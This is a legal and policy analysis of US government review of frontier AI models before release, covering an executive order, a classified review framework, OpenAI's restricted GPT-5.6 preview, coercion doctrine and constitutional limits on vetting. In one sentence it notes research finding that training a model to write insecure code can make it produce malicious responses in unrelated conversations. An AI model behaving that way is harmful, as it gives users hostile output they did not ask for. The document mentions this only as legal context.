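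A boycott would put the most pressure on a developer. Anthropic estimated that the 2026 measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year, and it feared losing both defense contractors and federal agencies as customers. An order barring defense contractors from using unvetted models, even for private work, would push nearly every developer into testing. But the government could not defend that kind of order in Lin's court, and the 2018 act does not support it either, because the exclusions it allows cover only agencies' own contracts and the subcontractors who work on them.

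## When does voluntary review become compulsory?

The government can invite developers to submit their models for review, as Executive Order 14409 does, without a statute as long as they are free to refuse. On June 26, 2026, 24 days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI kept its newest models from the public at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shut down a rival's best models. If a developer in OpenAI's position could not realistically refuse, the request was closer to a command, and the government would need a legal basis for it.

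### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design the review, in consultation with White House and Commerce officials. It has four steps:

1. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. A developer can ask for this while the model is still under development.
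2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model passes the threshold for a covered frontier model.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

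A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not define those partners or limit how long they may have the model to themselves, so in principle the public could wait much longer than a month.

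The change from the May draft matters less than it seemed because the new 30-day limit covers only the time before the partners get access. The May draft allowed 90 days, and David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump not to sign it, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was 30 days.

### What section 3(c) does and does not prevent

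In July, Axios' *Scoop* described the order as barring any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Section 3(c) is narrower. It reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for new models. The agencies designing the review therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority to license models.

Trump gave up very little by disclaiming, in section 3(c) of the order, the power to make review mandatory. The order cites no statute as authority for the review, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without one.

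Section 5 of Trump's order also preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department relied on that power for its June 12 order against Anthropic, so it did not violate section 3(c), whatever the action's other legal problems. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of section 3(c). They were hard to reconcile with the policy Trump had announced ten days earlier, but they did not violate the terms of his order.

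Section 3(c) clearly disclaims only one of the five duties, approval. "Preclearance" might also cover a waiting period that lasts until an official ends it. The section does not mention notice, test reports or access for testers. If the Commerce Department revived Biden's reporting rule under the DPA, a developer could not use section 3(c) to challenge it.

A developer could not enforce section 3(c) in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no legal rights against the government. A company facing a demand for a license would instead have to argue that no statute supported the demand. Trump could also revoke section 3(c) at any time.

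### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI rated it below the highest cyber-risk level in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. However, on one benchmark of hacking skill, it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, so officials who worried about Mythos had reason to look closely at Sol.

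OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It also says that, at the government's request, OpenAI was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the limited release on social media as "Bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

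The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners got access. The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving each customer's access. OpenAI's wording is weaker, since a company can give officials a list of its customers without letting them decide who is on it.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that all three models would be available to everyone on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

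With no law requiring any of it, the government obtained at least four of the five duties:

| Duty | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Notify the government | OpenAI told officials about its plans before the launch. |
| Report test results | OpenAI showed officials what the models could do. It has not said exactly which results it shared. |
| Give access for testing | CAISI tested the models with help from OpenAI's staff. |
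| Wait a set period | The public waited 13 days, though nobody had announced a fixed period in advance. |
| Obtain approval | Disputed. Axios' source described a green light, and the White House denied that any permission was needed. |

### The unpublished framework

OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview partly because officials were still working on the framework the order called for. The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Officials went through it with company representatives on August 4 but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not.

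Most public information about the framework comes from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. "National security risks" could include far more than the cyber capabilities named in the order. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would take part in the review.

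Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release. This makes sense for testing, but it means officials will usually make their requests after a company has finished its model and planned a launch, when a delay hurts it most.

The framework does not cover open models, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering adding them. Smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly absent from the briefings. Semafor reports industry concern that firms may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

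More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). On September 1, an advocacy group sued four federal offices for the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

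The administration kept working on the details with industry. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know who would review their models or how the government would define a covered frontier model. By the end of that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

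### Is this licensing under another name?

Conner argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, the government's steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He sees the June 12 order as an "implicit threat" to every other developer and OpenAI's limited release as the first result.

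Conner worries most that officials could misuse such a power in secret. For example, they could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a better-connected competitor released its own. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to letting a President do so without rules or oversight.

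People who usually want less regulation than Conner does have made the same charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, said on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

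The administration can fairly reply that no law makes it an offense to release a model without review, and that GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than half of the 30 days. Conner cites Anthropic as a company that was punished, but Anthropic had not refused testing. By its own account, it had let the government attack Fable 5's safeguards before release. The export order followed a dispute over a specific weakness found later.

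That last point does little to reassure developers, because if Anthropic cooperated with testers and still lost its model, passing the review doesn't protect a company. The Brennan Center concludes that if the 30 days ran out while the government and a developer still disagreed, the developer could apparently go ahead, but would risk "legal and financial backlash".

Officials seem to have an informal veto, which is not quite the same as licensing. Under a licensing law, a company must get permission, but it also knows what it has to prove, how long the decision may take and where to appeal. A developer today needs no permission and has none of those protections. Officials can use their veto only if companies believe that ignoring it would hurt them more than a delay would.

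#### What the companies say

Shortly after Trump signed the order, lawyers treated joining as optional. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) told developers to consider "whether, when and on what terms" to take part. Three weeks later, OpenAI sounded less free to refuse. It wrote that government control over access should not become "the long-term default" because such control kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI had accepted the limits because it thought they were "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected more difficulty if it refused.

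But OpenAI did not say that anyone had threatened it, and it supports government testing in general. One of its executives told Politico, in a remark quoted by Just Security, that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Anthropic also favors mandatory testing and would let the government block the riskiest models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

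Companies may also cooperate because it benefits them. Just Security argues that the leading developers gain influence over the rules and a government seal of approval that smaller rivals lack. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies want to be in the government's "good graces". However, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the program is voluntary in name, but that a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a model as a security risk.

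Courts have had to distinguish a company's desire for an official's favor from its fear of the official's anger, which is hard because either motive can lead the company to do the same thing.

### When does a request count as coercion?

Officials may try to persuade a private company to do something, even forcefully, but they may not threaten it in order to suppress speech that the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission had sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. In the notices, the commission thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned the unsold copies.

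The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, so the state argued that the distributor was free to ignore the commission's notices. The Court agreed that ignoring them would have broken no law, but held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It also objected that the commission gave publishers no notice or hearing before listing their books.

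The White House's statement about GPT-5.6 resembles Rhode Island's defense in *Bantam Books*. The White House is probably right that OpenAI needed no permission, but under that decision, this does not settle whether OpenAI had a real choice.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court explained how to tell persuasion from a threat. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case go forward, asking whether a reasonable person would have understood her conduct, in context, as "a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech.

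Lower courts usually consider four things, which the justices accepted as a useful guide:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the person
- whether the person took the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned any bad consequences of refusing

No single factor decides the case. The Court added that the more direct an official's power, the less likely people are to feel free to refuse.

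*Vullo* reached the Court before anyone had to prove the allegations. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such allegations can be to prove. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that they had no standing to seek an injunction, meaning they had not shown a personal injury that the court could remedy. The platforms had begun removing such posts before most of the government's messages and had their own reasons to remove them. The plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular officials or show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again.

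*Constitutional Collision*, an analysis of White House AI policy by the law firm MBHB, describes a similar test, which requires a clear causal link and a substantial risk of future injury. It says that people who allege government censorship of an AI model's output may have trouble showing the causal link.

### Was the request to OpenAI coercive?

The government's power over OpenAI is the easiest part to show. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours by sending one letter. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, but a company with a launch planned cannot wait for a court to rule. The department also runs CAISI and BIS, and the head of BIS has named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. A developer could reasonably fear that anything it showed the testers would be used in an export order.

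The timing also supports the case that the request was coercive. According to Sacks, the export order followed Anthropic's refusal of an earlier request, and two weeks later OpenAI received a request of its own. Someone at OpenAI had very likely considered what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

There is much less evidence of what officials said. OpenAI called it a request, and neither side has published the messages. If an official explained why Sol's hacking capabilities were worrying and asked for two weeks to warn banks and utilities, that would be persuasion, but a judge would probably see a threat if the official mentioned that nobody wanted another Fable 5. Secrecy protects the government, because a plaintiff who cannot see the messages has to argue mostly from the surrounding events.

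OpenAI's preview shut out nearly all of its American customers, not only foreign ones, and export law does not let the Commerce Department forbid a sale to an American within the United States. If officials used the threat of an export order to get this result, they obtained a restriction that they could not have imposed under export law. The government might respond that it can always offer not to use a power it has, as a prosecutor does in a plea bargain, but this argument would be stronger if OpenAI had limited only foreign access.

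A complaint alleging all this would probably survive an early motion to dismiss, as the NRA's did. Winning at trial would probably also require documents or testimony about what officials told the company.

OpenAI would be the best plaintiff, but it has little reason to sue a government whose cooperation it wants for its next model. A customer who could not use GPT-5.6 during the preview would have to satisfy *Murthy*. Such a customer has better evidence of causation than the plaintiffs in that case had, because OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request, and Altman said the company had planned an open launch. The government could point to OpenAI's own reasons for a phased release in the same announcement, which included uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. OpenAI also said there that it would use the preview to test its safeguards.

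Proving that future injury is likely is the bigger obstacle. The customer got access in July, and a court will not order officials to stop something that has ended unless they are likely to do it again. The framework could help show that they are, since it describes a standing process for future models. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleged that new models were already going through the review in September. But a customer would need to show that a particular future model would probably face limits because of government pressure, which is difficult when the rules are secret.

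*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* also protect only speech, so a plaintiff relying on them would have to convince the court that releasing an AI model, or giving people its answers, counts as speech. If it does not, a developer could still argue that the government needs a statute to make developers delay a release. But the developer would have to prove that the government's request was really an order without the help of the two precedents that best explain how a request can become one.

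## Would free-speech and property rights stop a vetting order?

Congress could give the President the authority he lacks, but it could not remove the rights in the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which bind Congress too. Even under a clear vetting statute, a developer could argue that the government was censoring its speech, searching its property or taking its trade secrets without payment. These objections probably would not defeat vetting as a whole. They are strongest against an approval requirement with secret standards and no deadline, and Congress could address many of them by requiring public standards, time limits and quick access to a court.

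### Are a model's weights speech?

The main cases on software as speech arose from the export regulations, which the Commerce Department later used against Anthropic. In the 1990s two professors wanted to publish encryption source code, but the regulations required them to get a license first. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the license requirement restrained speech. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't.

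In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit rejected that comparison because a musical score cannot make anything happen merely by existing (Krause, 2026). The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. Defense Distributed, which publishes the files, lost because it alleged too little about these factors in its complaint.

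In August, the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement between the two circuits (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They argue that what code can do should affect how far the government may regulate it, not whether the First Amendment applies. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the Supreme Court's docket showed no decision yet on whether to hear the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

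Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects AI training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They compare weights to machine-readable object code, but they misread the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein* as denying object code protection. Krause points out that the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people used it expressively. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer shares them with another.

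The conclusion that model weights aren't speech may still be right, but it needs a better argument than that nobody discusses them number by number. Nobody discusses a song file that way either, and a recorded song is plainly speech. A better argument is that a song file plays what a musician chose to record, whereas weights convey very little to anyone until somebody runs the model and gives it a prompt.

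Under the Third Circuit's approach, the answer could vary from one release to the next. A university laboratory that posts weights with a paper so other researchers can check its results looks much like the professors in the encryption cases, unlike a company that installs similar weights on a client's servers to run a call center.

### Are its answers speech?

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers and users receive only its answers, so the free-speech argument against vetting it depends mainly on those answers.

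No appeals court has settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to the company's chatbot. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the question, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. The paper contrasts the ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a court applied ordinary defamation law as though the chatbot's output were a publisher's speech.

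*AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, argues for free-speech protection on the grounds that readers have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The second argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but it explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI may tell people.

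The mother in *Garcia* argued that output is speech only if a human being means to communicate something by it. She cited an earlier court's refusal to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. *Moody* also lends her argument some support. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Barrett's remark in that case that an algorithm may simply carry out a human choice, but Barrett also wondered whether that would still be true if a platform left the choice to an AI model.

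The argument from readers' rights is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on what a developer intended. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain both sides of a tax bill is in a similar position, and a court would probably protect many such answers even if it didn't treat the model as a speaker.

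### Does a test judge speech or function?

Even if the First Amendment protects an AI model's answers, the government may still regulate the model. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) argues that what matters is a regulation's purpose and how enforcing it would affect speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that target what speech communicates, so the government must show that such a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Content-neutral rules face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

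The government would argue that its tests measure what a product can do. That argument is strong for tests of hacking ability. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit said that instructions a programmer gives to a computer are never protected speech, and a model that scans a network, finds a flaw and runs an attack is giving instructions to computers. Executive Order 14409 limits its review to cyber capabilities, which would make a mandatory version easier to defend in court.

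The government's First Amendment argument works less well for biological weapons. Directions for growing a pathogen are text for a human reader, and Mark and Scher accept that a court would treat them as speech and might apply strict scrutiny to a rule against them. So the First Amendment could make it harder for the government to test for a danger that might kill far more people.

Mark and Scher think a vetting rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack. But the law covered only help given to the groups or coordinated with them, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. Releasing a model to the public is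 much closer to independent speech, so the case would better support a rule against helping a named terrorist group use a model than a rule covering all public releases.

A stronger objection concerns side effects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it produce malicious responses in conversations unrelated to code. A developer could therefore object that changes made to pass a safety test might also alter the model's answers about politics. Mark and Scher reply that better understanding of models could probably reduce such effects, but that hope about research is a weak legal defense. A government lawyer could more simply argue that testing a model does not change it. The objection is strong only when officials can withhold approval until the developer retrains the model.

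If officials tested models for political bias and blocked the release of those that failed, they would be judging the content of speech, and courts would almost certainly strike down the rule.

### What the TikTok case adds

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld without dissent a security law that had a drastic effect on speech. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US operation or stop serving the country. Everyone accepted that a sale within the 270-day deadline was commercially infeasible, so the law amounted to a ban on a platform with more than 170 million American users.

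The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. It accepted the government's aim of keeping Americans' personal data from China, an aim unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. The Court deferred to Congress's reasonable prediction that China might take the data, even if it had not yet done so. It also refused to strike down the law merely because a milder measure might have worked.

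A government defending a vetting statute would cite all of this. Its evidence about hacking would also be about future harm. A 30-day delay is far milder than a ban, especially when people can keep using older models and competitors' products in the meantime.

The Court noted limits to its decision, though. TikTok had a foreign owner subject to Chinese law, and the justices wrote that "A law targeting any other speaker would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry". They also declined to rely on the government's classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, welcomed that refusal and doubted that the law was content-neutral. He accepted the result partly because the government had spent years negotiating with TikTok and studying alternatives.

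A President acting alone would have a weaker case. Congress passed the TikTok law by 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, after a House report on the problem, and the Court deferred above all to Congress's judgment. Courts also defer to the executive on national security, but a letter that gives a company 90 minutes to withdraw a model provides little careful reasoning for a judge to defer to.

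### Permission before release

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. The government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A federal judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

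Licensing is a form of prior restraint that courts sometimes accept, on conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner in Baltimore showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still threw out his conviction, because a censor could hold up a film for a long time before any judge looked at it. It required three safeguards:

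- The censor must bear the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the license or go to court.
- The court must then decide promptly.

Later cases also require clear standards, so that an official can't refuse a license on a whim. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* found that the encryption rules gave officials too much discretion and included too few of these safeguards. That ruling counts against using export licenses to vet AI models.

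Mark and Scher argue that approval of AI models could satisfy the courts because a licensing system can include such protections, and that a content-neutral system wouldn't need them. The second claim goes too far. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), on permits for gatherings of more than 50 people, the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures but still required adequate standards and effective review by a court. A vetting system would need at least those standards and that review, even if it tested only for hacking. Many of the software cases they cite also involved laws that punished people for distributing certain programs, and such laws are easier to defend than a rule that makes everyone ask permission first.

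Still, their main point seems right. A statute could say which capabilities count as dangerous, give testers 30 days, let the developer release the model if testers miss that deadline, and send disputes to a court that must rule within weeks. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court read similar limits into a law on obscene imports, giving customs officials 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it. Two or three months is a long time for an AI developer, but it is better than waiting for an official who has no deadline.

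The existing voluntary review would make a poor licensing system because its threshold is classified. If the government made the review compulsory without changing it, a developer could argue that nobody outside the government can tell whether officials apply the threshold fairly.

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also requires that people have fair notice of what the law forbids. Krause rejected a fair-notice challenge to New Jersey's gun-file law, which names the kinds of file it covers and what a printer must be able to make with them. Developers would have much less notice of what a secret threshold covers. The government could reduce the problem by measuring each model early and telling its developer the result, as the June order lets developers request, but a court would probably also want some public account of what is being measured.

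### When the government wants to look inside

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. A government demand to examine an unreleased model that the company has kept secret is very likely a search, whereas a federal tester who signs up for a public chatbot and questions it like any other customer is not conducting one.

That would not make the demand unlawful. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police, because an owner who refused could be jailed without first having a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. The city could have demanded the registers without a warrant by using an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without showing probable cause, as long as the hotel could challenge it before facing a penalty.

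An AI developer should therefore be able to contest a demand for access before being fined for refusing. The government might claim an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* the Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify despite centuries of regulation, so the AI industry, which has no general federal regulator, is unlikely to. A developer that gets a hearing may still lose. The hearing would mostly let it challenge excessive demands, such as one for a full copy of the weights when testers could do the same work on the developer's servers.

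The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to sell them, and the agency could use some of it to judge competitors' applications or disclose it to the public. The Court held that this could be a taking of data submitted while a 1972 law promised secrecy, but not of data submitted after Congress changed the terms in 1978, because Monsanto then knew the new terms and chose to apply anyway.

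A vetting statute could likewise specify in advance what testers will see and whom they may tell. But the bargain in *Monsanto* may not apply to every product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted the loss of part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts replied that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The government would argue that a model with strong hacking skills is closer to a pesticide, which would be a fair point in defense of a test for that danger but harder to extend to every large model.

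Testing a model on the developer's own servers is probably not a taking of property, since the developer keeps both the model and its secrets. If officials kept a copy of the weights and passed them to a rival, the developer would have a very strong takings claim, and an even stronger one if they had promised confidentiality. The usual remedy is money, so such a claim could make careless vetting very expensive but would rarely persuade a judge to stop it.

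### Three cases compared

#### A hosted model

A statute might require a developer to let CAISI test a new chatbot for hacking skills on the company's servers, 30 days before release. The developer could argue that the delay keeps answers from millions of readers. The rule would probably still survive if the developer could contest the demand before paying a penalty, because the test concerns the model's function, the delay is short and other chatbots remain available. If CAISI could also refuse approval, the statute would likely be struck down unless it set public standards and provided quick review by a judge.

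#### Openly published weights

A developer that wants to post a model's weights for anyone to download has a stronger speech claim, because its purpose is to publish and researchers can study and change what they receive. Harvard Law Review links the export rules' exclusion for published software to First Amendment values of free access to information. The government's safety argument is also stronger, because the release is irreversible, and a court might accept a longer review for that reason.

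The developer, however, has almost no trade-secret claim. It can hardly demand much compensation for officials seeing a model a few days before it planned to release it to everyone. It could still object to an unreasonable search before publication, and it would have a real complaint if the government kept the weights and then forbade their release.

#### A report of test results

A reporting duty compels a company to speak but doesn't restrict what else it can say. Courts usually accept rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but are much more suspicious of government demands for opinions on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A report that a model completed 20 of the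 32 steps in a simulated attack states a fact about a product. Requiring the developer to explain whether its model spreads extremism would be much closer to the California law.

Developers challenging a vetting order could quote President Trump's own December 2025 order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Commerce Secretary to identify any state laws that may make companies "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". The same limit applies to the federal government. But the order does not suggest that every reporting duty is unconstitutional, and a President's opinion about state laws does not bind a court.

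The Fourth Amendment is unlikely to block such a report either. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said the FTC could require special reports if it had authority to ask, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant. Test results for a named model would easily meet the last two conditions. A demand for every document about every experiment might not meet them, and it would also include far more trade secrets than the government needs to judge whether a model can break into a network.

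## How would a court challenge to a vetting order unfold?

A developer that thinks a vetting order is unlawful has to sue the right defendant, bring a claim the court can hear, and get a ruling before the delay it objects to ends. A hypothetical case illustrates these problems.

Suppose the President signs an order that forbids the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the NSA has had 30 days to test it. The order cites the DPA and the President's constitutional powers, and directs the Commerce Department to enforce the ban. The department writes to every company about to launch such a model, warning of fines and prosecution. One of them, Larkfield, had planned to release a new chatbot in two weeks.

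### Who can sue?

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Larkfield has standing because the order forbids something the company was about to do. Courts let companies challenge a ban without first risking punishment, so Larkfield can sue before releasing the chatbot.

A customer has more to prove. Suppose a software firm has built a product around the new chatbot and cannot launch without it. The order harms the firm only indirectly, by restricting Larkfield, but that can be enough to let it sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of rules for carmakers because the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. The firm must also show that Larkfield would supply the model if the judge lifted the ban. The same problem could have come up in Legion LegalTech's suit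 over the June export order. Anthropic was not a defendant, as TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* points out, so the judge could not have ordered it to switch Fable 5 back on.

To sue the federal government, a state needs an injury of its own, not just residents who would like to use the chatbot. Missouri had one in *Biden v. Nebraska* because canceling student loans would have cost a loan company the state had created about $44 million a year in fees. Harm to a state university with a signed contract for Larkfield's model might also count as an injury to the state.

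### Why the President is not the defendant

Larkfield cannot sue the President under the APA, even though he signed the order. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts sued after losing a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held that the President, who sends the final figures to Congress, is not an agency under the APA. Courts are also very reluctant to issue orders directly to a President.

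Larkfield would therefore sue the Secretary of Commerce, as the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer in 1952. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California accepted this approach in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government argued that she could not declare President Trump's directive against Anthropic unlawful. She replied that the President was not a party and that the company only wanted to stop agencies from carrying out the directive.

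The APA covers only final agency action. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had taken such action when they ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products. Five others had taken steps to comply but had not clearly made a final decision, so Anthropic lost its APA claim against them, though it still won its free-speech and due-process claims. The Commerce Department's letter to Larkfield should count as final because it threatens penalties on a known date. If the department had sent nothing, Larkfield would have a harder time showing final action.

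The government can also object that the agency is exempt from the APA because it is using the President's power. The DPA gives its powers to the President, who delegates them to agencies. Some district judges have treated an agency using such delegated power as if it were the President, whom the APA doesn't cover, but others have disagreed. If Larkfield's judge accepted the objection, Larkfield would lose its APA claim.

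### Three ways to argue that the order lacks authority

Larkfield's best claim is the ordinary APA claim that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority. The judge would interpret the DPA without deferring to the department's reading. Since nothing in the DPA supports a fixed 30-day hold on a finished product, Larkfield would probably win.

If the APA claim fails for procedural reasons, Larkfield could ask for ultra vires review, an older procedure for stopping officials who act beyond their legal power. Texas and a landowner used it to challenge a license for storing nuclear waste in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), but lost in the Supreme Court. A legal mistake by the agency is not enough for this kind of review. The agency must have violated a "specific prohibition" in a statute, and the challenger must have no other adequate way to get into court. The justices compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary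 pass", a desperate throw in football that seldom works.

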